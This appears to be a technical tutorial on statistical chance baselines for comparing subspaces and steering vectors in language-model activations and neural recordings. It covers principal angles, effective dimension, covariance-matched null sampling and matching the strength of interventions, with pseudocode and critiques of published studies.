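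Because the spread is so narrow, a tiny excess over chance can be statistically significant. A sum of 5.7 would be more than three standard deviations above chance, but the excess is about a third of one dimension out of 64. For large subspaces, the size of the excess is usually more informative than the p-value.

### Scores that use the raw weights

These formulas require orthonormal bases. Skipping orthonormalization may do little harm in the baseline, because random Gaussian columns in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. But real concept directions are often strongly correlated, and using them without orthonormalizing can produce "cosines" larger than 1.

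Scores that keep the lengths and correlations of the original vectors need their own chance values. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads of dimension 128 in a 768-dimensional residual stream. It derives an expected similarity of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, for two randomly initialised heads, and a simulation gives the same number. The overlap formula would have given 128/768, or 0.167. A random Gaussian matrix stretches some directions more than others, and scores that keep this stretching give two independent random heads a lower similarity than scores that remove it.

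Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how strongly one attention head feeds into a later one. The score is the Frobenius norm of the product of the two heads' weight matrices, divided by the product of the matrices' individual norms. If one matrix is rotated at random, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream, regardless of the matrices' singular values. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so a typical chance score is 1/√768, or about 0.036.

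Yamagiwa and colleagues criticise this score for giving extra weight to directions with large singular values. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between their own score and the composition score are 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. A pair that is far above chance on one score may therefore not be far above chance on the other.

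### The largest cosine

The expected overlap describes the average principal angle, but papers often report the smallest angle or the best-aligned pair of directions. Because this pair is selected from all possible pairs between the two subspaces, its cosine is much larger than the average even when the subspaces are unrelated.

Johnstone gives the joint distribution of all the squared cosines between two random subspaces, which is called the Jacobi orthogonal ensemble. Write x₁, …, x_m for the squared cosines, with m no larger than n and m + n no larger than d. Their joint density is proportional to the product of three factors:

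- x_i^((n−m−1)/2) for every i
- (1 − x_i)^((d−m−n−1)/2) for every i
- |x_i − x_j| for every pair

When m is 1, the third factor disappears and the rest is the Beta distribution for a direction and a subspace. For larger m, the third factor is close to zero whenever two squared cosines are nearly equal. The squared cosines therefore tend to spread out, making the largest considerably larger than the mean.

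When m and n are much smaller than d, the entries of AᵀB are almost independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/√d. The singular values of AᵀB then range from about |√n − √m|/√d to about (√n + √m)/√d. For two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the upper end is (4 + 4)/64, or 0.125.

Johnstone's more precise formulas place the upper edge of the cosines at sin((γ + φ)/2), where sin²(γ/2) = (m − ½)/(d − 1) and sin²(φ/2) = (n − ½)/(d − 1). In the example, γ/2 and φ/2 are both 0.0616 radians, so the edge is about 0.123. The largest cosine has a median of about 0.115, slightly below this edge, and exceeds 0.129 about 5% of the time. Its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalues of many kinds of random matrix.

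The mean squared cosine for the same subspaces is only 16/4,096, or 0.0039, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.0625. A cosine of 0.12 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero for two single random directions, but it is unremarkable for the best-aligned pair from two random 16-dimensional subspaces. In GPT-2 small, two random 64-dimensional subspaces usually contain a pair of directions with a cosine of about 0.54.

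Johnstone proves the approximation for subspaces whose dimensions grow in proportion to d. It worked reasonably well in simulations with dimensions as small as 5, but the spaces simulated were much narrower than a language model's. Simulation is safer when the p-value matters. The largest principal cosine is also different from the largest cosine in a search through many separate directions, which needs its own correction.

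### Very large subspaces

High-dimensional random subspaces need not be nearly orthogonal. *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the distribution of the angles between two subspaces whose dimensions, m and n, are fixed fractions of a large total dimension d. The cosines of these angles lie between two limits, the larger of which is √((m/d)(1 − n/d)) + √((n/d)(1 − m/d)).

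When both subspaces have half the dimensions of the space, this limit is 1, and the angles spread evenly from 0° to 90°. Two random 384-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream would have an average angle of about 45° and several angles close to zero. Larger subspaces must share some directions exactly. For example, two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space always share at least 400 + 400 − 768 = 32 dimensions.

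Subspaces defined by the share of variance they explain may need hundreds of dimensions, which raises the overlap expected by chance. An overlap of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship between two 4-dimensional subspaces, but it is the chance value for two subspaces that each have half as many dimensions as the activation space.

### Different summaries have different chance values

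The mean cosine, mean squared cosine, largest cosine and mean angle can each summarise the same set of principal angles. The chance values for two random subspaces of equal dimension k in a 4,096-dimensional space are as follows.

| k | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Typical largest cosine | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.00024 | 0.012 | 89.3° |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.00098 | 0.05 | 88.5° |
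| 16 | 0.053 | 0.0039 | 0.115 | 87.0° |
| 64 | 0.106 | 0.0156 | 0.24 | 83.9° |
| 2,048 | 0.64 | 0.5 | almost 1 | 45° |

The mean cosine is smaller than the square root of the mean squared cosine, because squaring gives more weight to the larger cosines. For k = 16, the mean cosine is 0.053 and the square root is 0.0625. The mean angle has no simple formula for small k, so researchers usually simulate it.

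Mixing up two columns can create or hide a result. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For each kind of question, they searched for a subspace that holds a particular quantity, such as the starting month. They tested a candidate by copying its contents from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. They compared the subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition using the mean cosine of the principal angles.

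The baseline was 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. For a width of 4,096, the mean cosine of such pairs is about 0.053. A reader who mistook the score for the more common mean squared cosine would expect a chance value of 0.0039 and think a chance-level result of 0.053 was more than 13 times chance.

The best subspaces for months and weekdays had only 8 dimensions, for which the chance value is about 0.037. Feucht and colleagues found that the similarity between the answer subspaces rose far above the 16-dimensional baseline around layers 16 to 20, so the mismatch in dimension cannot explain the main result. The mismatch could matter in layers where the similarity is close to 0.05.

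A more serious limitation is that the search for each subspace started inside the principal components that explained at least 90% of the variance, while the random subspaces could lie anywhere in the 4,096 dimensions. Some of the similarity might therefore come from the shared starting region, and an isotropic baseline cannot rule that out. The rise and fall across layers is some evidence against this explanation, but a baseline drawn from the same principal components would test it directly.

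### Checking published baselines

Readers can also use the formulas to check a published baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* gives a mean angle of 88.7° between random subspaces. The paper trains one set of linear classifiers to predict the correct answer from a model's activations, and another to predict the answer the model would choose. Each classifier has one weight vector per answer option. Adding the same vector to all of them does not change which option scores highest, so the paper subtracts their mean. With four options, each set's vectors then span a subspace of at most three dimensions.

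Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean cosine of about 0.022, which gives a mean angle of about 88.7°. This agrees with the published value, which came from 100 random draws.

In the middle layers, the mean angle between the two real subspaces was 60 to 80°. Even at 80°, the squared cosine is 0.03, about 40 times the chance value of 3/4,096. In the late layers, the angle rose to nearly 90°, as expected for unrelated subspaces. This is evidence that the alignment disappears, but not that the model actively keeps the two subspaces apart.

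*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* also projected real activations onto the two subspaces and compared the projections with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The chance value of CKA was as high as 0.2, even though the random subspaces were almost perpendicular to the real ones. Projections onto nearly perpendicular subspaces can correlate because real activations have uneven variance. The dimensions alone are therefore not enough to predict the chance value of a score that uses activations.

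A baseline of about 90° is not always right. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied SAE directions that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma 2 2B. It measured the median principal angle between the subspaces that these directions span in different layers. For comparison, it picked 100 less active SAE directions at random in each layer and reported median angles near 90°, which it described as expected.

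Two uniformly random 100-dimensional subspaces of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream have a median angle of about 80°, so a reader who assumed a baseline of 90° would mistake this chance value for modest overlap. If the angles for the less active directions really were close to 90°, these directions overlapped less across layers than uniformly random ones would.

Rounding can hide differences in very large spaces. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) compared 36-dimensional subspaces that describe how a model's outputs respond to changes in newly added blocks. The output space has almost 12.9 million dimensions (2 × 128 × 50,257). All 36 angles between random subspaces fell between 85° and 90°, the last bin in the paper's table. In one comparison of two trained models, about 15 of the 36 angles were below 85°, which the paper interprets as a small shared core, with the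 remaining directions rotated to be nearly orthogonal.

The 15 angles are certainly far smaller than chance would produce. The remaining 21 directions may also overlap much more than chance, but the table cannot show whether they do. The largest cosine between random subspaces of this size is about 0.003, so practically all random angles are above 89.8°. An angle of 86° has a cosine about 20 times larger, yet it falls in the same bin as the random angles.

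For some claims, the isotropic value is useful mainly as a second reference point. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes and found that the networks came to represent the processes in nearly orthogonal planes of a 120-dimensional residual stream. Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/120, or about 0.017, so randomly drawn planes would also be expected to be nearly orthogonal.

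Shai and colleagues instead compared the overlaps with those in randomly initialised networks, where the planes overlapped substantially. The drop during training is evidence that the network learned to separate the processes.

### Pseudocode and formulas

The following pseudocode samples from the isotropic null distribution of any summary of the principal angles. The function `score` should be the same one that produced the observed value, with the same divisor and any squaring.

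```
random_direction(d):
    g = d independent standard normal numbers
    return g / length(g)

random_basis(d, k):
    G = d-by-k matrix of independent standard normal numbers
    Q, R = reduced_QR(G)
    return Q                          # d-by-k, orthonormal columns

principal_cosines(A, B):              # A and B need orthonormal columns
    return singular_values(transpose(A) * B)

isotropic_null(A, n, draws, score):   # A is the real subspace's basis
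    d = number of rows of A
    repeat draws times:
        B = random_basis(d, n)
        record score(principal_cosines(A, B))
    return recorded values
```

Rounding errors can push a singular value slightly above 1, so the code should cap the cosines at 1 before converting them to angles. If the observed score involved centring the vectors or removing a shared component, the random vectors should go through the same steps.

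The formulas below give quick checks on the output. The approximations assume that m, n and k are much smaller than d. The "±" values are one standard deviation.

| Measurement | Isotropic chance value | Example with d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two directions | Mean 0, standard deviation 1/√d | 0 ± 0.0156 |
| Squared cosine of two directions | Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2), mean 1/d | 0.00024 |
| Share of a direction's squared length in a k-dimensional subspace | Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2), mean k/d | k = 50: 0.0122 ± 0.0024 |
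| Length of a unit vector's projection onto that subspace | About √(k/d) | k = 50: 0.11 |
| Sum of squared principal cosines | Mean mn/d, standard deviation about √(2mn)/d | m = n = 16: 0.0625 ± 0.0055 |
| Subspace overlap (mean squared cosine) | Mean max(m, n)/d | m = n = 16: 0.0039 ± 0.0003 |
| Largest principal cosine | Slightly below (√m + √n)/√d | m = n = 16: about 0.115 |
| Mean principal cosine or mean angle | Simulate | m = n = 16: 0.053 or 87.0° |

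## Sampling random subspaces that follow the data's covariance

The isotropic formulas give chance values that are too low when a few dimensions hold most of the variance. A covariance-matched baseline corrects for this by an amount that depends on how many dimensions share the variance.

### Effective dimension

The covariance matrix C has a trace, tr C, which is the total variance. The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is

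d_eff = (tr C)² / tr(C²).

Neuroscientists often use d_eff to describe recordings of many neurons, as *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex associated with one- and two-handed oromanual dexterity* does. If k dimensions share the variance equally and the others have none, d_eff is k. If three dimensions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, d_eff is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²), or 2.

The effective dimension, d_eff, sets the typical size of a chance cosine. Let x and y be independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C. Along the principal components, the coordinates of each vector are independent, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The dot product of x and y is a sum of coordinate products, each with mean zero and variance λᵢ², so the dot product has variance Σλᵢ² = tr(C²). The squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ = tr C, so the product of the two lengths is about tr C.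 The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about √tr(C²)/tr C = 1/√d_eff. With equal variances, this is the isotropic value, 1/√d.

Suppose two concept directions have a cosine of 0.25 in a 4,096-dimensional space. Under isotropy, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, so 0.25 is 16 standard deviations from zero. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation is 0.141, and the same cosine is only 1.8 standard deviations from zero. In that case, about 8% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine at least that large in absolute value.

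The approximation assumes that the lengths of the vectors don't vary much, which fails when one dimension dominates. If one of 4,096 dimensions holds half the variance and the rest is evenly spread, d_eff is about 4 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true value is about 0.34. Simulation is better when the effective dimension is below ten or so.

Some language models are well inside that range. If one component holds a share p of the variance, d_eff is at most 1/p², so published variance shares give an upper bound. Reblitz-Richardson found one dimension holding 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, which implies an effective dimension of at most 2.9. In the model studied in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, the first component held 92.2% of the variance, which implies an effective dimension below 1.2. Rescaling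 the activations to length 1 cut that share to 26.1% and raised the limit to about 15. For OLMo-3, the largest share was 1.4%, so the limit is above 5,000 and almost uninformative.

Small samples make the effective dimension look too low. For n activations from an isotropic d-dimensional Gaussian, the estimate is about nd/(n + d), so 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions would give roughly 800. Researchers should add activations until the estimate settles. They should also check whether a few tokens with unusually long activation vectors account for most of the variance, since cosines ignore length.

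The value 1/√d_eff is an average over pairs of random directions. For a fixed direction u, the expected squared cosine with a random draw is roughly uᵀCu/tr C, the share of the total variance that lies along u. A direction along a component with 10% of the variance has a typical chance cosine of about 0.3, while a direction with average variance still has one near 1/64. Two concept directions from the same layer can therefore have very different chance cosines.

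### What a shared mean does to cosines

Covariance describes deviations from the mean, but raw activations also contain the mean itself. Write two unrelated activations as μ + e and μ + f, where e and f are independent deviations. Their dot product averages ‖μ‖², and their squared lengths average ‖μ‖² + tr C. Their typical cosine is therefore about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr C).

Unrelated activations have a typical cosine of 0.5 if the squared length of the mean equals the total variance, and 0.9 if it is nine times the total variance.

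Contrastive directions don't have this problem, because subtracting two class means cancels μ. The problem does affect comparisons of the class means themselves. It also affects principal components extracted from uncentred activations, because the first component will point roughly along μ. Leaving the activations uncentred can also greatly reduce the effective dimension. For example, if the activations have a variance of 1 in each of 50 dimensions and a mean of squared length 50 orthogonal to them, the effective dimension is 50 with centring and 100²/(50 + 50²), or about 3.9, without it.

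The random vectors need the same centring as the real ones. Comparing uncentred class means with centred random draws would make almost any two classes look related.

### Preparing a movement and making it

The subspace version of this baseline comes from *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. Each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, so the first monkey's recordings lie in a 127-dimensional space. The monkeys saw a target in one of eight positions, waited for a signal, and then reached for the target. Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement. The researchers tested whether the two kinds of activity used the same dimensions, as existing models predicted.

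Elsayed and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing rate over trials and then subtracted, at each moment, its mean over the eight reaches. This left only the differences between reaches. They took the top ten principal components from 300 milliseconds of preparation and another ten from 300 milliseconds around the movement, and compared them with an alignment index:

A = tr(D_moveᵀ C_prep D_move) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₀)

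The columns of D_move are the ten movement components, C_prep is the covariance of the preparatory activity, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest singular values of C_prep. The numerator is the preparatory variance that lies in the movement subspace. The denominator is the most preparatory variance that any ten-dimensional subspace could capture. The index is 0 if the movement subspace contains no preparatory variance and 1 if it contains as much as possible.

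Unlike subspace overlap, this index weights dimensions by their variance. Suppose that, in three dimensions, preparatory activity has variances of 4, 1 and 0 along the axes, movement activity has variances of 0, 3 and 1, and we keep the top component of each. The preparatory component is the first axis and the movement component is the second. These are perpendicular, so their overlap is 0. But preparatory activity has a variance of 1 along the second axis, out of a possible 4, so the alignment index is 0.25. Swapping the roles of preparation and movement gives 0, because movement activity has no variance along the first axis. To remove this asymmetry, *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* averages the two versions.

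To find the index expected by chance, Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance of the neural activity over the whole task and drew 10,000 random subspaces according to it. The measured index was close to zero in both monkeys and lower than the random indices (p < 0.001). Recordings from an earlier experiment with more varied reaches gave the same result.

An isotropic baseline would have made such a finding hard to establish. A uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace of a 127-dimensional space captures 10/127, or 7.9%, of the variance on average. If the top ten components capture 90%, the isotropic index is 0.079/0.9, or about 0.09. An index near zero would then be hard to distinguish from chance, since any two small random subspaces of a large space are nearly orthogonal. Covariance-matched subspaces favor the dimensions where neural activity varies most, so their chance index is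 higher and the real index can fall clearly below it.

However, the higher chance value also makes it easier to conclude that two subspaces are orthogonal. If preparation and movement each filled ten dimensions, chosen independently and uniformly at random from the 127, their average overlap would be about 0.08. But the combined activity would fill only 20 dimensions. Random ten-dimensional subspaces of those 20 overlap by 0.5 on average, so the two unrelated subspaces would seem far more orthogonal than chance.

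The result is therefore good evidence that preparation and movement don't draw on a common pool of dimensions. It is weaker evidence for Elsayed and colleagues' suggestion that the two subspaces are actively misaligned, since subspaces placed independently could also produce a low index. Their comparison with theory doesn't depend on this baseline. They simulated four published models of motor cortex, and all had significantly higher indices than the real neurons.

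Shuffling the neurons' labels in one condition gives a chance value closer to what independent placement would give. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits* uses this control for a related measure of overlap between covariance matrices. The shuffle keeps the variances along the principal components but changes which neurons contribute to each. For a language model, one could randomly rotate one of the two sets of activations, which also keeps the variances and randomises the orientation.

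Orthogonal subspaces can still carry related information. Elsayed and colleagues fitted a linear map from the monkeys' activity in a two-dimensional preparatory subspace to their later activity in a four-dimensional movement subspace. The map explained 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other, and it worked on reaches left out of the fit.

### Drawing the subspaces

Elsayed and Cunningham (2016) released their sampling code as *rand_subspaces*, which builds a null distribution for any summary statistic the user supplies. A short way to draw covariance-matched subspaces is to use the activations themselves. Multiplying each centred activation by its own standard normal number and adding up the results gives a random vector. If the rows of X are the n centred activations and g contains the n random numbers, this vector is Xᵀg. Its covariance is XᵀX = (n − 1)C, where C is the sample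 covariance, and the factor n − 1 changes only the vector's length. Orthonormalising k such vectors, each drawn with new random numbers, gives a random k-dimensional subspace.

```
covariance_matched_basis(X, k):       # rows of X are activations
    X = X - mean of the rows
    G = n-by-k matrix of independent standard normal numbers
    Q, R = reduced_QR(transpose(X) * G)
    return Q                          # d-by-k, orthonormal columns

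covariance_matched_null(A, X, k, draws, score):
    repeat draws times:
        B = covariance_matched_basis(X, k)
        record score(principal_cosines(A, B))
    return recorded values
```

Setting k to 1 gives random directions. The standard deviation of the cosines between many pairs of them should be close to 1/√d_eff unless d_eff is small. The number of activations has to be well above k. If a researcher centres the real activations separately at each token position, they have to centre X the same way. The same draws can be used as random steering vectors, but their strength then has to be matched too.

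With covariance-matched sampling, it matters whether one subspace is random or both are, because the chance value depends on how much variance the fixed subspace contains. In an isotropic baseline, the two choices are equivalent. The pseudocode holds the tested subspace A fixed, which controls for A's position. Elsayed and colleagues drew both sets of dimensions at random, which gives the chance value for a typical pair. For a claim about two particular subspaces, it is reasonable to hold each fixed in turn and report the higher chance value for a claim of overlap, or the lower one for a claim of orthogonality.

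The effective dimension is not enough to predict the overlap of larger subspaces. When one of 4,096 dimensions holds half the variance, as in the earlier example, almost every random ten-dimensional subspace nearly contains that dimension. Only one of the subspace's ten dimensions can align with it, though, and the other nine are spread over the rest of the space. Two such subspaces have an expected overlap of about 0.08, more than 30 times the isotropic value of 0.0024. Dividing k by the effective dimension of 4 would give 2.5, which is impossible because overlap cannot exceed 1.

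Details of the sampling procedure can change the null distribution without changing its mean. Heming, Cross and colleagues (2019) cite the procedure of Elsayed and colleagues in *Independent representations of ipsilateral and contralateral limbs in primary motor cortex*, but describe it differently. They pooled the activity from both conditions, extracted its principal components, and picked two sets of ten, with higher-variance components more likely to be picked. Any two components in these sets are either identical or perpendicular.

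Suppose 20 components have equal variance. Two randomly picked sets of ten components have an average overlap of 0.5, as do two ten-dimensional Gaussian subspaces. But the standard deviation is 0.115 for the picked sets and 0.035 for the Gaussian subspaces. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore be less than one standard deviation below chance for the picked sets, but nearly three for the Gaussian subspaces. If a paper reports only that it sampled "according to the covariance", readers can't tell which standard deviation applies.

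The real and random comparisons also need to have the same noise. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) built a network model of motor cortex. They found a much lower alignment index than for random subspaces, both in the model and in recordings from a monkey. Noise added random dimensions to the simulated activity, which lowered both the real and the random index. A chance value estimated from clean activations would therefore be too high for noisy ones, and could make their subspaces look unusually orthogonal.

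### A recent use in the human hippocampus

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied how the hippocampus keeps track of several positions at once. They used the same method on 726 neurons recorded from 21 epilepsy patients. The patients played a game where they steered an avatar with a joystick to catch moving prey, and some also had to avoid a predator.

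Chericoni and colleagues divided the screen into 36 squares and calculated each neuron's average firing rate for each position of the avatar, which gave a "self" map. They made similar maps for the prey the player eventually caught, the prey that wasn't caught, the predator and the player's gaze. The top ten components of the self maps had an alignment index of 0.15 with the maps for the caught prey, 0.12 with those for the uncaught prey, 0.17 with those for the predator and 0.24 with those for gaze. To estimate chance for each comparison, they drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance of the two sets of maps combined. All four indices were below chance (p < 0.001).

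The same numbers would support the opposite conclusion against an isotropic baseline. Ten random dimensions out of 726 capture 1.4% of the variance, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. The indices for the two kinds of prey are at least six times that. The predator and gaze comparisons used only 176 and 152 neurons, which raises their isotropic values to about 0.08 and 0.09, but the real indices are still at least twice as high. The maps seem to overlap more than independently placed subspaces would, but less than subspaces drawn from a common pool. Chericoni and colleagues call them "semi-orthogonal", which is fair if both baselines are considered.

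Measurement noise could also explain the low indices, because if two noisy estimates of the same map disagree, their subspaces will look partly orthogonal. Chericoni and colleagues split the trials in half and compared the covariance of the self maps between the halves. The self maps from the two halves resembled each other more than they resembled the uncaught-prey maps in every split, but more than they resembled the caught-prey maps in only 48% of splits. The comparison isn't quite even, because the self and prey maps came from the same trials and could share noise. Still, the evidence for a separate subspace looks considerably weaker for the caught prey than for the uncaught prey.

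A claim of orthogonality therefore needs, as a second reference value, the alignment that two samples from the same condition would show. The brain–computer interface study *Closed-loop error damping* estimates this by comparing subsets of data from one condition. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* instead uses a cross-validated index, because trial-by-trial noise would otherwise make even identical conditions score slightly below 1. It describes this bias as usually small, but the size of the bias depends on how much data each map is based on.

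### When matching the covariance removes the finding

The main objection to covariance matching is that it counts some real overlap as chance. Two concept subspaces may overlap because both lie in the dimensions where activations vary most. The matched random subspaces lie there too, so they overlap to a similar degree, and the overlap between the concept subspaces does not look unusual.

Sometimes that is the right answer. If two concept directions both had a large component along a dimension that mainly tracks vector length, like the dominant one in *Falsehood and Impossibility*, their cosine would reflect a difference in length between the classes and would not be evidence that the model represents the concepts similarly.

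But a dimension may also have high variance because the model uses it heavily for the concepts in question. In that case, the matched baseline can't test whether the high-variance dimensions themselves matter, which is also a limitation of the principal-component baseline in *SteerCheck*.

The choice of inputs can create this problem by itself. If half the prompts in a dataset are harmful and half are harmless, the difference between the classes adds variance along the harmfulness direction. If this added variance is a tenth of the total, covariance-matched directions will have a typical cosine of about 0.3 with the harmfulness direction, so the concept's own signal raises the threshold for detecting it. Subtracting each class's mean before estimating C removes this contribution. Another option is to estimate C from ordinary text at the same layer and token positions, which is better for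 studying how the model's activations vary in general.

If the chance value falls sharply after either change, the concept probably accounted for much of the variance. If it stays high, the overlap comes from dimensions that are active whether or not the concept is present. That makes an artefact more likely but doesn't prove one, since a model might use the same dimensions for many purposes.

### Reporting both baselines

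Because the objection has no general answer, papers should usually report both the isotropic and the covariance-matched values. Which baseline is stricter depends on the claim. The covariance-matched baseline is usually stricter for a claim that two subspaces overlap more than expected by chance, while the isotropic baseline is usually stricter for a claim that they are more orthogonal than expected by chance.

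Many published comparisons match only the number of dimensions. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* counts two subspaces as significantly close if their principal angles are below the 5th percentile for 1,000 random subspaces of the same dimension. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* compares how well subspaces predict, and builds random subspaces from Gaussian matrices so that larger subspaces have no advantage.

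| Observed overlap | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above both chance values | The subspaces align more than uneven variance would produce |
| Above isotropic, within the covariance-matched range | The subspaces share dimensions, and uneven variance is enough to explain it |
| Above isotropic, below the covariance-matched range | The subspaces share some dimensions, but fewer than typical subspaces of the active space |
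| Within the isotropic range, below the covariance-matched range | The subspaces are as separate as independent placement would make them |
| Below both | The subspaces avoid each other, if measurement noise can't explain it |

The last row is rarely attainable for small subspaces of a language model, because their isotropic chance value is already close to zero.

A full report gives both baselines, as in this invented example: "The two four-dimensional subspaces overlapped by 0.20. Uniformly random subspaces overlapped by 0.001 on average, and covariance-matched ones by 0.15, with a 95th percentile of 0.24." The subspaces overlap far more than they would if placed independently and uniformly at random, but the data's uneven variance could account for all of it. Reporting only the uniform baseline would make the same result look like an overlap 200 times chance.

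The report should also state which activations went into C, how the researcher centred them, the effective dimension, and whether one subspace or both were random. Without the effective dimension, a reader can't judge how much difference the covariance matching made.

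## Matching the strength of random and tested interventions

Comparing a steering vector with a random one is fair only if both interventions are equally strong. Strength can mean the vector's length, the angle through which it turns the activation, or how much it changes the model's predictions. Two vectors matched on one of these measures usually differ on the others, and those differences could explain the result.

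### Equal length

According to Luo and colleagues, the standard control is to scale the random vector to the length of the steering vector and add it in the same places. Each vector then moves the activation the same distance, but the two may turn it by different angles or leave it with different lengths.

Suppose a random vector and a steering vector are each as long as the activation h. The random vector is almost perpendicular to h, so adding it turns the activation by about 45° and makes it about 1.41 times as long. If the steering vector has a cosine of −0.5 with h, adding it turns the activation by 60° and leaves its length unchanged.

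To separate the two changes, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear classifiers recognised concepts such as toxicity about as well after the activations were rescaled to length 1, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. Length still affected fluency. Under strong steering at a fixed angle, a modest increase in length cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of up to 1.8. A random vector could therefore do more or less damage than a steering vector simply because it changes the activation's length differently.

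### Equal angle at constant length

Rotating the activation instead of adding to it removes this difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ = d − (d·a)a/‖a‖² is the part of d perpendicular to a. The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of the result is ‖a‖²(cos²α + sin²α) = ‖a‖².

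For example, let a = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and d = (1, 0, 0). Then d⊥ is (0.64, 0, −0.48), and dividing it by its length gives (0.8, 0, −0.6). A rotation of 30° moves the activation to about (4.60, 0, 1.96), which also has length 5.

Rotating an activation a by the same angle α also moves it the same distance, 2‖a‖ sin(α/2), whichever direction it is rotated toward. This does not control for how strongly the model responds to each direction. Keeping the activation's length constant also has a drawback at high strength, as Aparin and Gaintseva's perplexity results show.

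Some steering methods rotate each activation to a fixed cosine with the concept direction instead of rotating it by a fixed angle. Using the same target cosine for a random direction matches the two interventions poorly, because their starting cosines differ. If an activation has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept direction, raising it to 0.5 takes a rotation of about 12.5°. Its cosine with a random direction starts near zero, so reaching 0.5 takes about 30°.

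### Why equal length is not equal dose

Some directions change the model's predictions far more than others of the same length. For small pushes, a short derivation shows how much.

Let p_y be the model's original probability for token y. The model computes it from a score called a logit. Adding cv to the activation, where v is a unit vector, changes that logit by about c·g_y, where g_y is the rate at which the logit changes along v. The new probability is

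q_y = p_y exp(c·g_y) / Σ_z p_z exp(c·g_z).

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = ln Σ_z p_z exp(c·g_z) − c Σ_y p_y g_y.

For small c, the first term is approximately c times the mean of g plus ½c² times its variance, with both taken over tokens weighted by their original probabilities. The means cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½c² Var(g).

A push that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the push changes their logits by +0.2 and −0.2, the variance of the changes is 0.04 and the predicted KL is half that, 0.02, compared with an exact value of 0.0199. With changes of +2 and −2, the predicted KL is 2, but the exact value is 1.33.

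The variance equals vᵀFv, where F is a d-by-d matrix called the local Fisher information, so

KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes this matrix as F = JᵀHJ. The matrix J describes how a small change in the activation affects the final layer. H is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final layer into logits, under the model's current prediction. F therefore depends on the prompt and the layer.

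Two vectors of equal length produce equal KL only if vᵀFv is the same for both. For a uniformly random direction, vᵀFv averages tr(F)/d, the mean eigenvalue of F. For a direction along F's top eigenvectors, it can be hundreds of times higher.

Wang and colleagues measured how uneven F is by its effective rank. In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank was 2 to 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. At the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than about eight. They computed the second figure within a 50-dimensional approximation of F, so it leaves out any weak sensitivity spread over the other 4,046 dimensions.

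Suppose that the model's output is equally sensitive to eight of 4,096 activation dimensions and insensitive to the rest. A random unit vector then produces, on average, 1/512 of the KL divergence produced by a unit vector inside those eight dimensions, and would have to be about 23 times as long to match it. A steering vector with no special connection to its concept could easily have a larger effect than random vectors of equal length just because it lies partly in the sensitive dimensions.

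### Equal KL divergence on neutral prompts

Matching the KL divergence removes this advantage. Luo and colleagues use the same approximation to show what is left to test. If s is a score for the behaviour of interest, a small push changes it by about c·vᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Setting the KL to κ fixes c at √(2κ/vᵀFv), so the change in the score is about

√(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

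At a fixed κ, a direction does well if it moves the behaviour a lot relative to how much it disturbs the predictions overall.

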